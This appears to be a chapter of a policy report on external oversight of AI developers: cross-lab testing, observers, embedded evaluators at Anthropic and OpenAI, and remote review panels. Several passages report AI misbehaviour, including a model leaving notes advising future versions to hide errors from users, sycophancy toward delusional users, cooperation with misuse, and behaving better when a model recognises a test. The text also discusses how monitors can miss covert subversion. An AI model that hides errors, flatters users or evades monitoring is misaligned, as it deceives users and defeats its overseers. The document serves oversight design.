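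The two groups also relied on much of the same information from Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. METR could not directly verify these estimates, so an error might affect both reviews. METR had one source outside the company, because Anthropic allowed it to ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

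In 2026, Anthropic again sent METR a draft of the internal review, this time of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Neither company reviewed the other's safety argument, so the exercise was new testing rather than cross-reading in the strict sense.

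*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Each company had relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. In the largest test, an agent based on Claude invented difficult situations and held long conversations with each model, and Claude Opus 4 scored the model's behaviour.

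They found no model from either company to be "egregiously misaligned". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Claude Opus 4 with simulated users who wanted help with drugs, bombs or terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In extreme cases, models encouraged simulated users who appeared delusional, and Claude Opus 4 was among the models that did this most often.

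Having Claude run and score the tests could have favoured Anthropic's models, even though the scorer usually did not know which model it was judging. The good results for o3 suggest that any bias was not decisive. Anthropic's researchers may also have put their own models at a disadvantage by running them without extended thinking, which lets them reason before answering, while o3 always reasons first. Bowman and colleagues avoid precise comparisons between the companies, partly because they had more access to their own models and more experience with them.

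A basic check of Bowman and colleagues' summary against the details would have helped readers. The summary ranks o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. A later passage groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which did worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. Both statements could be true if o4-mini did well enough elsewhere, but Bowman and colleagues should have explained how.

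VentureBeat reports that the two companies both found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks, and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 open to misuse. But a model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with direct harmful requests, so the finding that o4-mini cooperated with misuse may still stand. A cross-reader has to check that two tests measured the same behaviour before counting their results as agreement.

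The exchange had other limits. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, OpenAI said the tests were meant to find undesirable tendencies and were not full threat assessments. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools. All the models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

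The companies are also competitors. Each might want to embarrass the other, or to be gentle because the other was about to publish its own findings. They sensibly exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, but readers cannot see whether either company softened its findings in response. The companies could have published a list of the changes, or had an outside organisation compare the drafts with the final versions.

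### The same tests in several countries

Government institutes have tried a third arrangement, in which several teams test the same model together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced its first joint exercise in November 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

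If two sites get different results from the same test, they need to know whether the model behaved differently or the sites scored it differently. Suppose two institutes give a model the 200 virus questions. Site A counts 90 correct answers and site B counts 110. Each then marks the other's transcripts:

| | Marked by site A | Marked by site B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected at site A | 90 | 108 |
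| Answers collected at site B | 92 | 110 |

Site B marks 18 more answers correct than site A does, whichever set of answers it marks. The two sets differ by only two points under either marker, so the sites should compare their marking rules. If the table had shown 91 instead of 108 and 109 instead of 92, the markers would have agreed and the two sets of answers would have differed. In that case, the sites would compare prompts, tools and settings, and run the test again at each site, since a model's score also varies by chance.

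## Observers and embedded evaluators

An observer records what each site does when it runs a test. Without that record, two sites that get different scores from the same test cannot find the cause. The observer gives no opinion on the model, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the developer and judges both the model and its safeguards.

If a developer's team runs a virus test, dislikes the score and runs it again, the observer records that the team discarded the first run after seeing the score, along with the team's stated reason. The embedded evaluator decides whether the second score fairly measures what the model can do. Different people should do the two jobs. An evaluator who chose which transcripts to read can't report impartially on whether that choice was sensible, and an observer who has already called the model dangerous may look harder for faults that support that judgment.

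### Observers in European research funding

The European Commission and the partnerships that distribute EU research money appoint outside experts as observers for particular calls. Under Horizon Europe, observers advise on how the evaluators apply the criteria, whether they follow the published procedure and treat applicants fairly, and what the organisers should change next time. Observers can sit in on meetings and read assessments, but they may not give opinions on the proposals or on the evaluators' views of them.

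Observers usually conclude in their published reports that the procedure is sound, and they recommend small changes. Hayes wanted clearer scoring terms in the European health call, and EU-Rail's reports cover matters such as the length of the panels' working days. This work is useful because evaluators who are busy arguing about a proposal rarely notice that two of them use "significant" differently. But an observer cannot tell a funder whether the best proposals won. The funder also appoints the observer who reviews its procedure, which may be one reason the verdicts are so mild.

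An observer can also miss problems that occur in meetings they don't attend. Hayes attended 17 consensus discussions in a call with 39 proposals. If each proposal had one discussion and Hayes had picked them at random, the chance of seeing a problem that occurred in only one discussion would have been 44%. For a problem that occurred in three, the chance of seeing it at least once would have been 83%. A review of one AI model by one panel is small enough for the observer to attend every meeting.

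### What to record during an AI evaluation

Grant evaluators make their important decisions in meetings, but in an AI evaluation, one person working alone may make an important decision by stopping a run that looks wrong. The observer should therefore start on the day the team finalizes its test plan.

A developer can make a model look safer by discarding runs. Suppose the model answers each of the 200 virus questions correctly 60% of the time, so its average score is exactly the danger threshold of 120. The score will vary by about 7 points from run to run by chance, and a single run is about equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. If the team runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 112 and fall below 120 around 97% of the time. No reader of the developer's file could detect the problem, because every number in it would be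 genuine.

Most discarded runs have an innocent explanation, such as a crashed server or a typo in the prompt. The observer needs to record whether anyone saw the score before the team discarded the run, because it matters whether the team would have discarded it regardless of the score. The entries in this table are invented.

| What to record | Sample entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the test plan | The plan allowed ten attempts per question. The team allowed three, to save computing time. | Fewer attempts can make the model look weaker |
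| Discarded runs | The team dropped run 2 because of a wrong prompt. It already knew the score, 124. | Somebody should check whether the other runs used the same prompt |
| Time pressure | The model arrived three days late, leaving two days to read refusals instead of five. | The team may have counted refusals as inability |
| Who spoke | The virologist questioned item 12. The chair moved on without an answer. | The panel may have lost an objection |
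| Who decided | The head of product approved the final threshold. The safety lead disagreed. | The person with authority may not be the one who signed the report |

Software can log the time, settings and score of every run more reliably than a person taking notes. The observer records the team's reasons and conversations, and can compare these notes with the log. If the log has 14 runs and the team's report mentions 11, the observer asks about the other three.

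Observers should keep quiet during the work unless a departure from the plan is about to spoil a test that nobody can repeat. In that case, they should tell the coordinator immediately instead of saving it for the report. Their presence also changes how the team works. A team that knows someone is noting its discarded runs will probably discard fewer. That improves the evaluation at hand, but it makes the observer's report poor evidence about how the team works at other times.

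### Why outsiders want access before the final model exists

A test of a finished model can come too late, however well it is observed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint (the last saved version of a model before release) could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, because those arose much earlier in development.

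Apollo's first reason is that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or corrupt the training of its successor during that time. The second is that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Questioning the model won't reveal whether the company's monitors cover all of its internal uses, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. The third is that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it. For that reason, Apollo Research (2026) had already called in May for deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

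Training records can contain evidence that a test of the finished model would miss. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tests only the finished model might catch it hiding an error, but would not learn when this behaviour started or which rewards encouraged it.

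None of this requires an evaluator based permanently at the company. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when it beats the previous best model during training, after a major update, or when outside researchers find a way to get better performance from it. Repeated visits would address much of Apollo's first reason at lower cost, but little of the second, because visiting testers don't see how the company runs from day to day. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues for a permanent presence on those grounds. He thinks many of the worst risks come from institutional decisions, such as how to set up a training run, and that the moment to intervene may come long before release.

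Evaluators who are present can still miss things. METR needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, and by then everyone knew what to look for. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs much better than an outsider can. But it argues that finding a scheming model takes skills that building one does not, and that a specialist group can spread the cost of those skills over several developers. The cost can be spread this way only if several developers give the group access.

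Embedded evaluation takes considerable staff time. Apollo's project at OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years, to cover one family of questions. Leicht describes METR as the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator and investigator, but doesn't think anyone should rely on a single organisation. Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, and The Indian Express reports that this fear shaped the autumn's negotiations over access.

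### What Anthropic agreed with its evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow the industry's pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to give such evaluators "employee-like access". Neither defined the phrase. Cafeteria staff and the head of alignment research have very different access, so what evaluators can see depends on which employees' access they are given.

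Anthropic responded to that on 15 October. Reuters reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

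METR keeps the six-person team separate from the rest of its staff, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also deprives the team of help from colleagues, who might recognise a problem they have seen at another company.

Anthropic's arrangements with SecureBio and Accenture are much narrower. The company says it gives newer partners less access until they have shown that they can protect confidential information and have the necessary skills. It is also talking to Hugging Face, which now belongs to the chip maker Nvidia.

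After receiving benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewing researchers, METR concluded in a November 2026 report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that this work began well before the embedded evaluation and is separate from it. Outside evaluators can thus answer a well-defined question without being embedded in a company, if the company supplies the data. The embedded programme will have to show its value on questions that nobody knew to ask in advance.

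### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls the outsiders "assessors" and gives each organisation a separate task, as Mowshowitz and ITPro describe. The table lists these organisations alongside Anthropic's three.

| Host and evaluator | Task | Known access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Six people, with access like that of the internal risk teams |
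| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow, at the lowest of three levels |
| Anthropic: Accenture (Faculty) | Adversarial testing, alignment and safeguards | Limited, at an early stage |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff |
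| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of its monitoring, agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for that run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Less than employee level, according to Transluce |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Researchers inside OpenAI, who report mainly to its own researchers |

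METR has the most freedom of OpenAI's four evaluators. Within the chosen run, it sets its own priorities, decides what to search for and can design new experiments as it learns more, but it can't choose a different run.

Apollo's project is the most closely defined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its subject as subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo is to judge four claims:

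1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them internally.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims suit a review because evidence could overturn each of them, but they need very different evidence. To check the first, Apollo needs the rewards and data from training. UA.News reports that OpenAI will supply relevant code, datasets, reasoning traces and rewards, and let Apollo question intermediate versions of models.

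The third is much harder, because a single clear attempt would refute it but no sample can fully confirm it. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and finds nothing. It could then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. If OpenAI's staff had run 10 million sessions, there could still have been up to about 3,000 attempts, even if Apollo recognised every attempt it read. OpenAI's list for the first stage includes "flagged behaviors", but its monitors have already caught those, so Apollo also needs a sample of the sessions that raised no alarm.

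OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to specific models and periods. It may withhold material that is technically impractical to share, poses a security risk or is valuable intellectual property, but it may not withhold material because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may consult, and Apollo can suggest others. Apollo works on OpenAI's equipment, and formal conversations must be recorded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

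### The argument over "employee-like access"

These terms do not match what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks employees help outsiders find blind spots. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired along with two other safety employees, had been its technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

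OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those most relevant to the claims under review. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he considers the pledge unfulfilled and hopes the pilot will lead OpenAI to fulfil it.

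Ahmad's point is fair for claims that someone has already written down. Reward records are better evidence of whether training rewarded subversion than a year of Slack messages. But the Hugging Face investigators found falsified transcripts they weren't looking for, and an evaluator confined to four claims has fewer chances to make such a discovery. Slack would help most with Apollo's second reason for being inside, the company's own procedures, because staff complain there about a monitor that doesn't work before anyone puts it in a report.

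The disagreement became public in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That part is reinforcement learning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, that they have contact with staff, and that Apollo can request more.

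The two statements are compatible. Records from OpenAI's largest run to date could support or refute the first claim for that model, but they can't show what other models did during internal use. Infobae notes that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and that OpenAI has not specified which part of Meinke's statement is wrong. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has broken an agreement or the two organisations read a loosely worded one differently. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

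That result would be embarrassing but legitimate. In November, Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step but said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It kept the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Readers should expect it to do so, because a finding of "no evidence of subversion" means little unless Apollo also lists the models and periods it never saw.

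Judging by the published terms, METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the September pledges, closer than any of OpenAI's four arrangements. But this comparison relies largely on Anthropic's own description, which METR's embedded team had not yet tested in a report.

### Developer staff who watch the evaluators

Some developers want to watch the evaluators. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams at work to prevent leaks. These employees work for the company under review and care what the evaluators find, so they would not be observers in the sense used for research panels.

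OpenAI held a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They still described their access to code, documents and technical staff as deep, and they found several vulnerabilities. Evaluators can therefore do useful work under escort, at least in a short technical review where the company wants its faults found.

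The proposal to escort evaluators has a reasonable purpose, since an escort can stop someone from photographing a screen, while a contract can only punish a leak after it happens. But the escort also learns what the evaluators search for, which transcripts worry them and how they score an answer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions they keep from developers, and an escort might see these.

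An escort may also discourage staff from speaking. An engineer who thinks a monitor is badly designed might tell an outsider in private, but will hesitate if the escort works for the manager who designed it. METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, and a permanent escort would make these impossible.

International nuclear inspections offer a useful precedent. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, a state may have its representatives accompany the inspectors, provided that this does not delay or otherwise impede them in their work. A developer could accept a similar condition, with a few practical additions:

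- The escort comes from the security department, not from a team whose work is under review.
- The escort may check what enters and leaves the room, but may not read the evaluators' screens, questions or notes.
- The escort reports suspected leaks to a named person and tells nobody else what the evaluators are investigating.
- Interviews take place without the escort.
- The evaluators keep a list of every delay or refusal, and the independent observer, if there is one, has a copy.

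Devices that record copying and printing would replace much of the escort's work without anyone listening to conversations. The company should also use those records only for security, because a complete log of searches reveals what an evaluator suspects about as clearly as watching over their shoulder would.

### Familiarity, capture and rotation

Capture means that people who oversee a company come to serve its interests instead of the public's, which can happen without bribery. Evaluators who eat lunch with the engineers every day may start to see an alarming result as the engineers do, as a known quirk that someone will soon fix. Leicht accepts that the familiarity that makes evaluators effective also makes them less inclined to confront their hosts. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks, according to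 The Indian Express.

There is no data yet on whether evaluators embedded in AI companies come to defer to them. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away. Bank examiners also have a less reassuring history than the comparison suggests. A 2009 review of supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim after the financial crisis, describes examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to challenge them. One supervisor told the reviewers of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. These accounts come from people looking back on the crisis, so they can't show how common the problem was.

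Researchers have better measurements of one form of rotation. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks on a fixed schedule, which makes it possible to compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, and that the more lenient state supervision was associated with higher rates of bank failure. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An evaluator can thus be too lenient with a company for reasons other than self-interest.

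The agencies took turns supervising each bank, which revealed that their standards differed. If each bank had always had the same supervisor, a lenient rating would have looked like evidence that the bank was healthy.

Evidence on individual inspectors comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the same factory before. This is consistent with familiarity making auditors more lenient, although some factories may simply have improved between visits, and the researchers did not assign auditors at random.

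Rotation brings in newcomers who don't know where to look. It also adds noise to the ratings. In *Noisy Experts?* (2024), Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found that the examiner's identity partly predicted a bank's rating, even with the bank's finances held constant. A worse rating after a change of examiner may therefore mean that the new examiner is stricter, rather than that the previous one had become too lenient.

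The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts long postings so that its inspectors know their plants well. It keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear plants and normally limits each one to seven years at a site. Knowing a plant well doesn't guarantee that inspectors will catch problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage developed.

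Seven years would be far too long in AI, where more than one new model can appear during a four-month project. For the current pilots, learning the company's systems in time is probably a bigger problem than growing too friendly with its staff. Rotation becomes important if the arrangements last. A team of six could replace two members every four months, so that each person stays a year and four members always have at least four months' experience.

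The change of staff also makes it easy to test for capture. Before the newcomers talk to anyone on the team, they and the two departing members separately rate the same claims from the same file. If the newcomers are consistently harsher, the team has to find out why. The newcomers may have overlooked a safeguard that takes months to understand, or the departing members may have stopped noticing a fault. The average gap over several rotations would show whether evaluators drift towards the company's view, since the quirks of individual newcomers would tend to cancel out.

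Replacing people doesn't help if the organisation that employs them has become too close to the developer. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before its team moved in, and its leaders will still want a good relationship with Anthropic after all six team members have left. Leicht thinks a legal requirement for embedded evaluation would help, because a developer couldn't then end the arrangement when it disliked the results. Evaluators would still have blind spots, so he also wants the government to oversee them, and he regards social capture as an open problem. A developer can start by letting a second organisation take over one part of the work each year, with access to the same records and no obligation to accept its predecessor's conclusions.

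## Panels that do not meet in person

The members of a review panel may live in different countries, unlike METR's team at Anthropic, which works in one office. In a distributed panel, members work from different places and deliberate by video, by telephone or in writing. This is cheaper and easier to arrange than a meeting in one room. The risk is that reviewers examine the evidence less thoroughly and nobody notices, because their ratings look much the same as those of a panel that meets in person.

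The experience with these formats comes from research funding, not AI. A format can affect four outcomes differently: the average score, how closely reviewers agree, how long they talk and who takes part, and how satisfied they are. For example, it can shorten the discussion without changing the average score. People who summarise this experience often merge the four outcomes and conclude that the format makes little difference.

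### How researchers compared the formats

Gallo, Carpenter and Glisson (2013), in *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application*, studied a US biomedical programme whose panels met in person in 2009 and 2010 and by telephone in 2011 and 2012. The panels scored about 1,600 applications under nearly the same procedure. Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion*, examined how discussion changed the scores in both settings. The applications and many of the reviewers were new each year, so the switch to telephone meetings may not have caused a difference between years.

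In the United States, NIH moved its grant panels to video in March 2020 and brought back some in-person meetings in 2022. The Center for Scientific Review's *Comparative Data on Face-to-face, Virtual, and Hybrid Format Peer Review Meetings* (2024) covers 82 in-person, 145 video and 62 hybrid meetings. In the hybrid meetings, some members sat together and others joined by video. The paper also includes survey answers from 3,833 reviewers. NIH did not assign the formats at random. For the first such comparison, in autumn 2022, the officials who ran the panels volunteered to hold meetings in person and considered their reviewers' preferences, according to the Center for Scientific Review (2023).

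The largest dataset comes from the EU's Marie Curie research grants. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* (Pina, Buljan and colleagues, 2021) covers 75,624 proposals from 2007 to 2018. Typically, three reviewers scored each proposal separately and then met to agree on a score. In 2016, these meetings moved online for two of the three types of grant.

*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these studies that applied two methods to the same applications, 134 of them submitted to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Two panel members scored each application in writing. The foundation funded the best and rejected the worst without discussion, and its panels met to decide on the 67 in the middle. The researchers then calculated which applicants would have won funding on written scores alone,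 with and without a third reviewer. The study therefore shows the effect of dropping the discussion, but it doesn't test moving it to video.

### Average scores

Average scores barely changed in any of these programmes. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, Gallo's panels gave average scores of 2.4 and 2.5 in the two in-person years and 2.3 in both telephone years. The average for Marie Curie fellowships went from 79.6 out of 100 in the last two years of in-person meetings to 79.0 online. For the training networks it rose from 79.9 to 82.1, but it had already been rising. Pina and colleagues had only a few years of data for each format, so their estimate of how the move changed that trend runs from −3.6 to +2.7 points a year, which is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect.

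NIH panels gave an average score of 38.0 when they met in person and 37.1 when they met by video, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90. Video panels were slightly more generous, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

A gap that small, 0.09 points on the 9-point scale that individual NIH reviewers use, can still matter in a safety review. Suppose a safety panel rates 60 claims from 1 to 9 and, because of a hurried video call, misses a fatal fault in one claim and gives it an 8 instead of the 2 it deserves. The panel's average rises by 6/60, or 0.1 points. Anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that meeting by video was harmless, even if the developer's whole conclusion depended on that claim.

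In the Swiss study, two methods with equal averages made different decisions about individual applicants. Both methods funded 72 of the 134 applicants by design, but 18 applicants got a different result when the two written scores replaced the panel's decision, and 26 did when the researchers added the third reviewer.

### Agreement between reviewers

Gallo and colleagues found that the correlation between individual reviewers' scores was between 0.84 and 0.87 in all four years. Telephone panels ended up no more divided than panels in a room. But these were final scores, which about ten panel members gave after hearing the same discussion, so they do not show whether a second panel would have reached the same result.

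The Marie Curie data have a different problem. Pina and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three individual scores from their mean, so scores of 70, 80 and 90 give (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or 6.7 points. Reviewers wrote these scores before the consensus meeting, and had always done so remotely, so the measure can't show how the meeting's format affected agreement. It therefore can't support Pina and colleagues' suggestion that in-person meetings "do not guarantee a better consensus", though that may be true.

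A better test would compare how far online and in-person meetings moved the consensus score from the average of the individual scores. Overall, the consensus score was within two points of that average for half of the proposals, so most meetings changed the score little in any format. Pina and colleagues published both sets of scores, so other researchers could run this test.

In the Swiss study, the two written scores led to the same decision as the official procedure for 86.6% of applications. That figure overstates agreement because it includes 67 applications that the panels never discussed. For the 67 they did discuss, agreement was 73%, or 64% with the third reviewer. Half of these would match by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.46 and 0.28, respectively. The 0.46 is probably too high as a measure of independent agreement, since the two reviewers also sat on the panel that made the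 decision.

Bieri and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, two independent panels agreed on 65% to 83% of applications. Dropping the discussion may therefore change the results no more than appointing a different panel would. For junior fellowships, that is a good argument for skipping the meeting. It is less reassuring for a safety claim, because the developer would like the result not to depend on either the choice of panel or whether it holds a discussion.

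The discussions may also have led the panels to consider more than the quality of the applications. Women had a success rate of 60% under the official procedure and 52% under the two written scores. Bieri and colleagues think the panels may have considered the foundation's aim of promoting women in research. A developer's release date could similarly influence a safety panel's discussion. Written ratings with reasons make such influence easier to spot.

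### The length and spread of discussion

Telephone panels spent less time on each application. Gallo's in-person panels averaged 23 minutes per application in 2009 and 29 in 2010, and the two years of telephone panels averaged 19 and 22. The 2009 panels had much heavier workloads than the others, so 2010 is the fairer comparison, and against that year the telephone panels spent 7 to 10 minutes less per application. Gallo and colleagues found a statistically significant decrease in discussion time. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a later synthesis, incorrectly reports that virtual meetings "did not significantly decrease discussion time" in this study.

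Video seems to have a similar effect. Two pilot video panels in the same programme averaged 15 and 17 minutes per application. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* reports that six unplanned panels held by web video at the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in October 2012 averaged 20 minutes, compared with 26 at earlier in-person meetings. However, *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer* describes an experiment by Pier's group as finding that in-person meetings used reviewers' time slightly more efficiently.

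Gallo and colleagues suggest that people who have travelled to a hotel for a meeting tend to digress, while people on the telephone want to get back to work. If so, the shorter telephone discussions may not lose anything useful. But if two assigned reviewers each present an application for five minutes, a 29-minute discussion leaves 19 minutes for everyone else, and a 20-minute one leaves 10. A panel member with an objection that nobody else has thought of has to raise it in that time.

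Gallo and colleagues found no correlation between the length of a discussion and the final scores or their spread. This suggests that extra minutes do not routinely change the result, but it would not reveal whether an objection was occasionally lost because time was short. In Carpenter and colleagues' analysis, discussion still moved 12.7% of applications across a theoretical funding line on telephone calls, which were shorter, compared with 10.0% in person. If these percentages cover all of the roughly 1,600 applications, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

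The length of a discussion also does not show who spoke. *Exploring virtual funding committee practices*, a study of committees at the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, stresses that scores alone cannot explain a panel's social dynamics. At NIH, a few members read each application closely, and the rest vote after hearing them. A vote by one of the other members outside the range of the readers' scores is a rough, indirect sign of independent thinking. Such votes made up 4.1% of the total in person and 3.3% by video. The Center for Scientific Review also states in its highlights that the readers changed their own scores more in person than by video, but its detailed figures (0.46 and 0.45 points) show no significant difference.

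Hybrid meetings shift the discussion towards the people in the room. On a scale from 1 to 5, remote members rated their own contribution at 3.49, about the same as reviewers in all-video meetings (3.46). Members in the room rated theirs at 3.82, higher than reviewers at fully in-person meetings (3.69). Apparently, remote members spoke as much as they would have on an ordinary video call, but those in the room spoke more than they would have at a fully in-person meeting. If a safety panel's only virologist has to join remotely, the chair should ask for the virologist's view first on every biological claim.

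### Reviewers' satisfaction

The clearest differences are in how reviewers rate the meetings. The table gives NIH's average ratings, where 5 is best. The effect size is the gap between the ratings for in-person and video meetings, in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | In person | Hybrid | Video | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' engagement | 4.58 | 4.45 | 4.13 | 0.62 |
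| Productive discussion | 4.61 | 4.53 | 4.34 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of the review | 4.70 | 4.66 | 4.53 | 0.30 |
| Own contribution to the discussion | 3.69 | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in voicing opinions | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.31 | 0.13 |

Reviewers also found it harder to concentrate by video, with an effect size of 0.60. Even so, 94% of those in video meetings rated the overall quality as good or excellent. Across all formats, 60% preferred meeting in person and 22% preferred video. Only 48% of reviewers answered the survey, and many had attended the format they already preferred, so the true differences between formats may be smaller or larger.

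Reviewers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Gallo's reviewers gave panel discussions 4.5 out of 5 for fairness and thoroughness in both settings. When the telephone reviewers were asked to compare the review's thoroughness with their past experience in person, the average was 4.0. *CSR Advisory Council Discusses Future Directions for Peer Review* (Seger, 2021) relates that in the first year of the pandemic, NIH reviewers reported that video meetings were about as good as in-person ones, with a slight loss of attention, but they were comparing video with their memories of meeting in person. The larger gap appeared once NIH could survey people at both kinds of meeting in the same period.

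Reviewers' satisfaction is weak evidence of a good review, because they don't know about objections they never heard. Their loss of attention is more worrying than their preference for meeting in person. A safety panel can address this by holding several short calls, each on a few claims, instead of one all-day call.

### Cost, recruitment and rank

Funders save a lot of money when panels do not meet in person. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's cost per reviewer per day fell from $1,314 to $324. Bieri and colleagues estimate that using only written scores would have saved the Swiss foundation 31 hours of meetings and about $91,000 in 2019, more than half the cost of its evaluation.

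For an AI review, the time saved by meeting online matters more than the money. At the American agency's prices, a panel of six would save about $12,000 by holding a two-day meeting online, only 2% to 4% of what Brundage and colleagues estimate their lowest level of audit would cost. But SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, and a day's travel in each direction would have used half of them.

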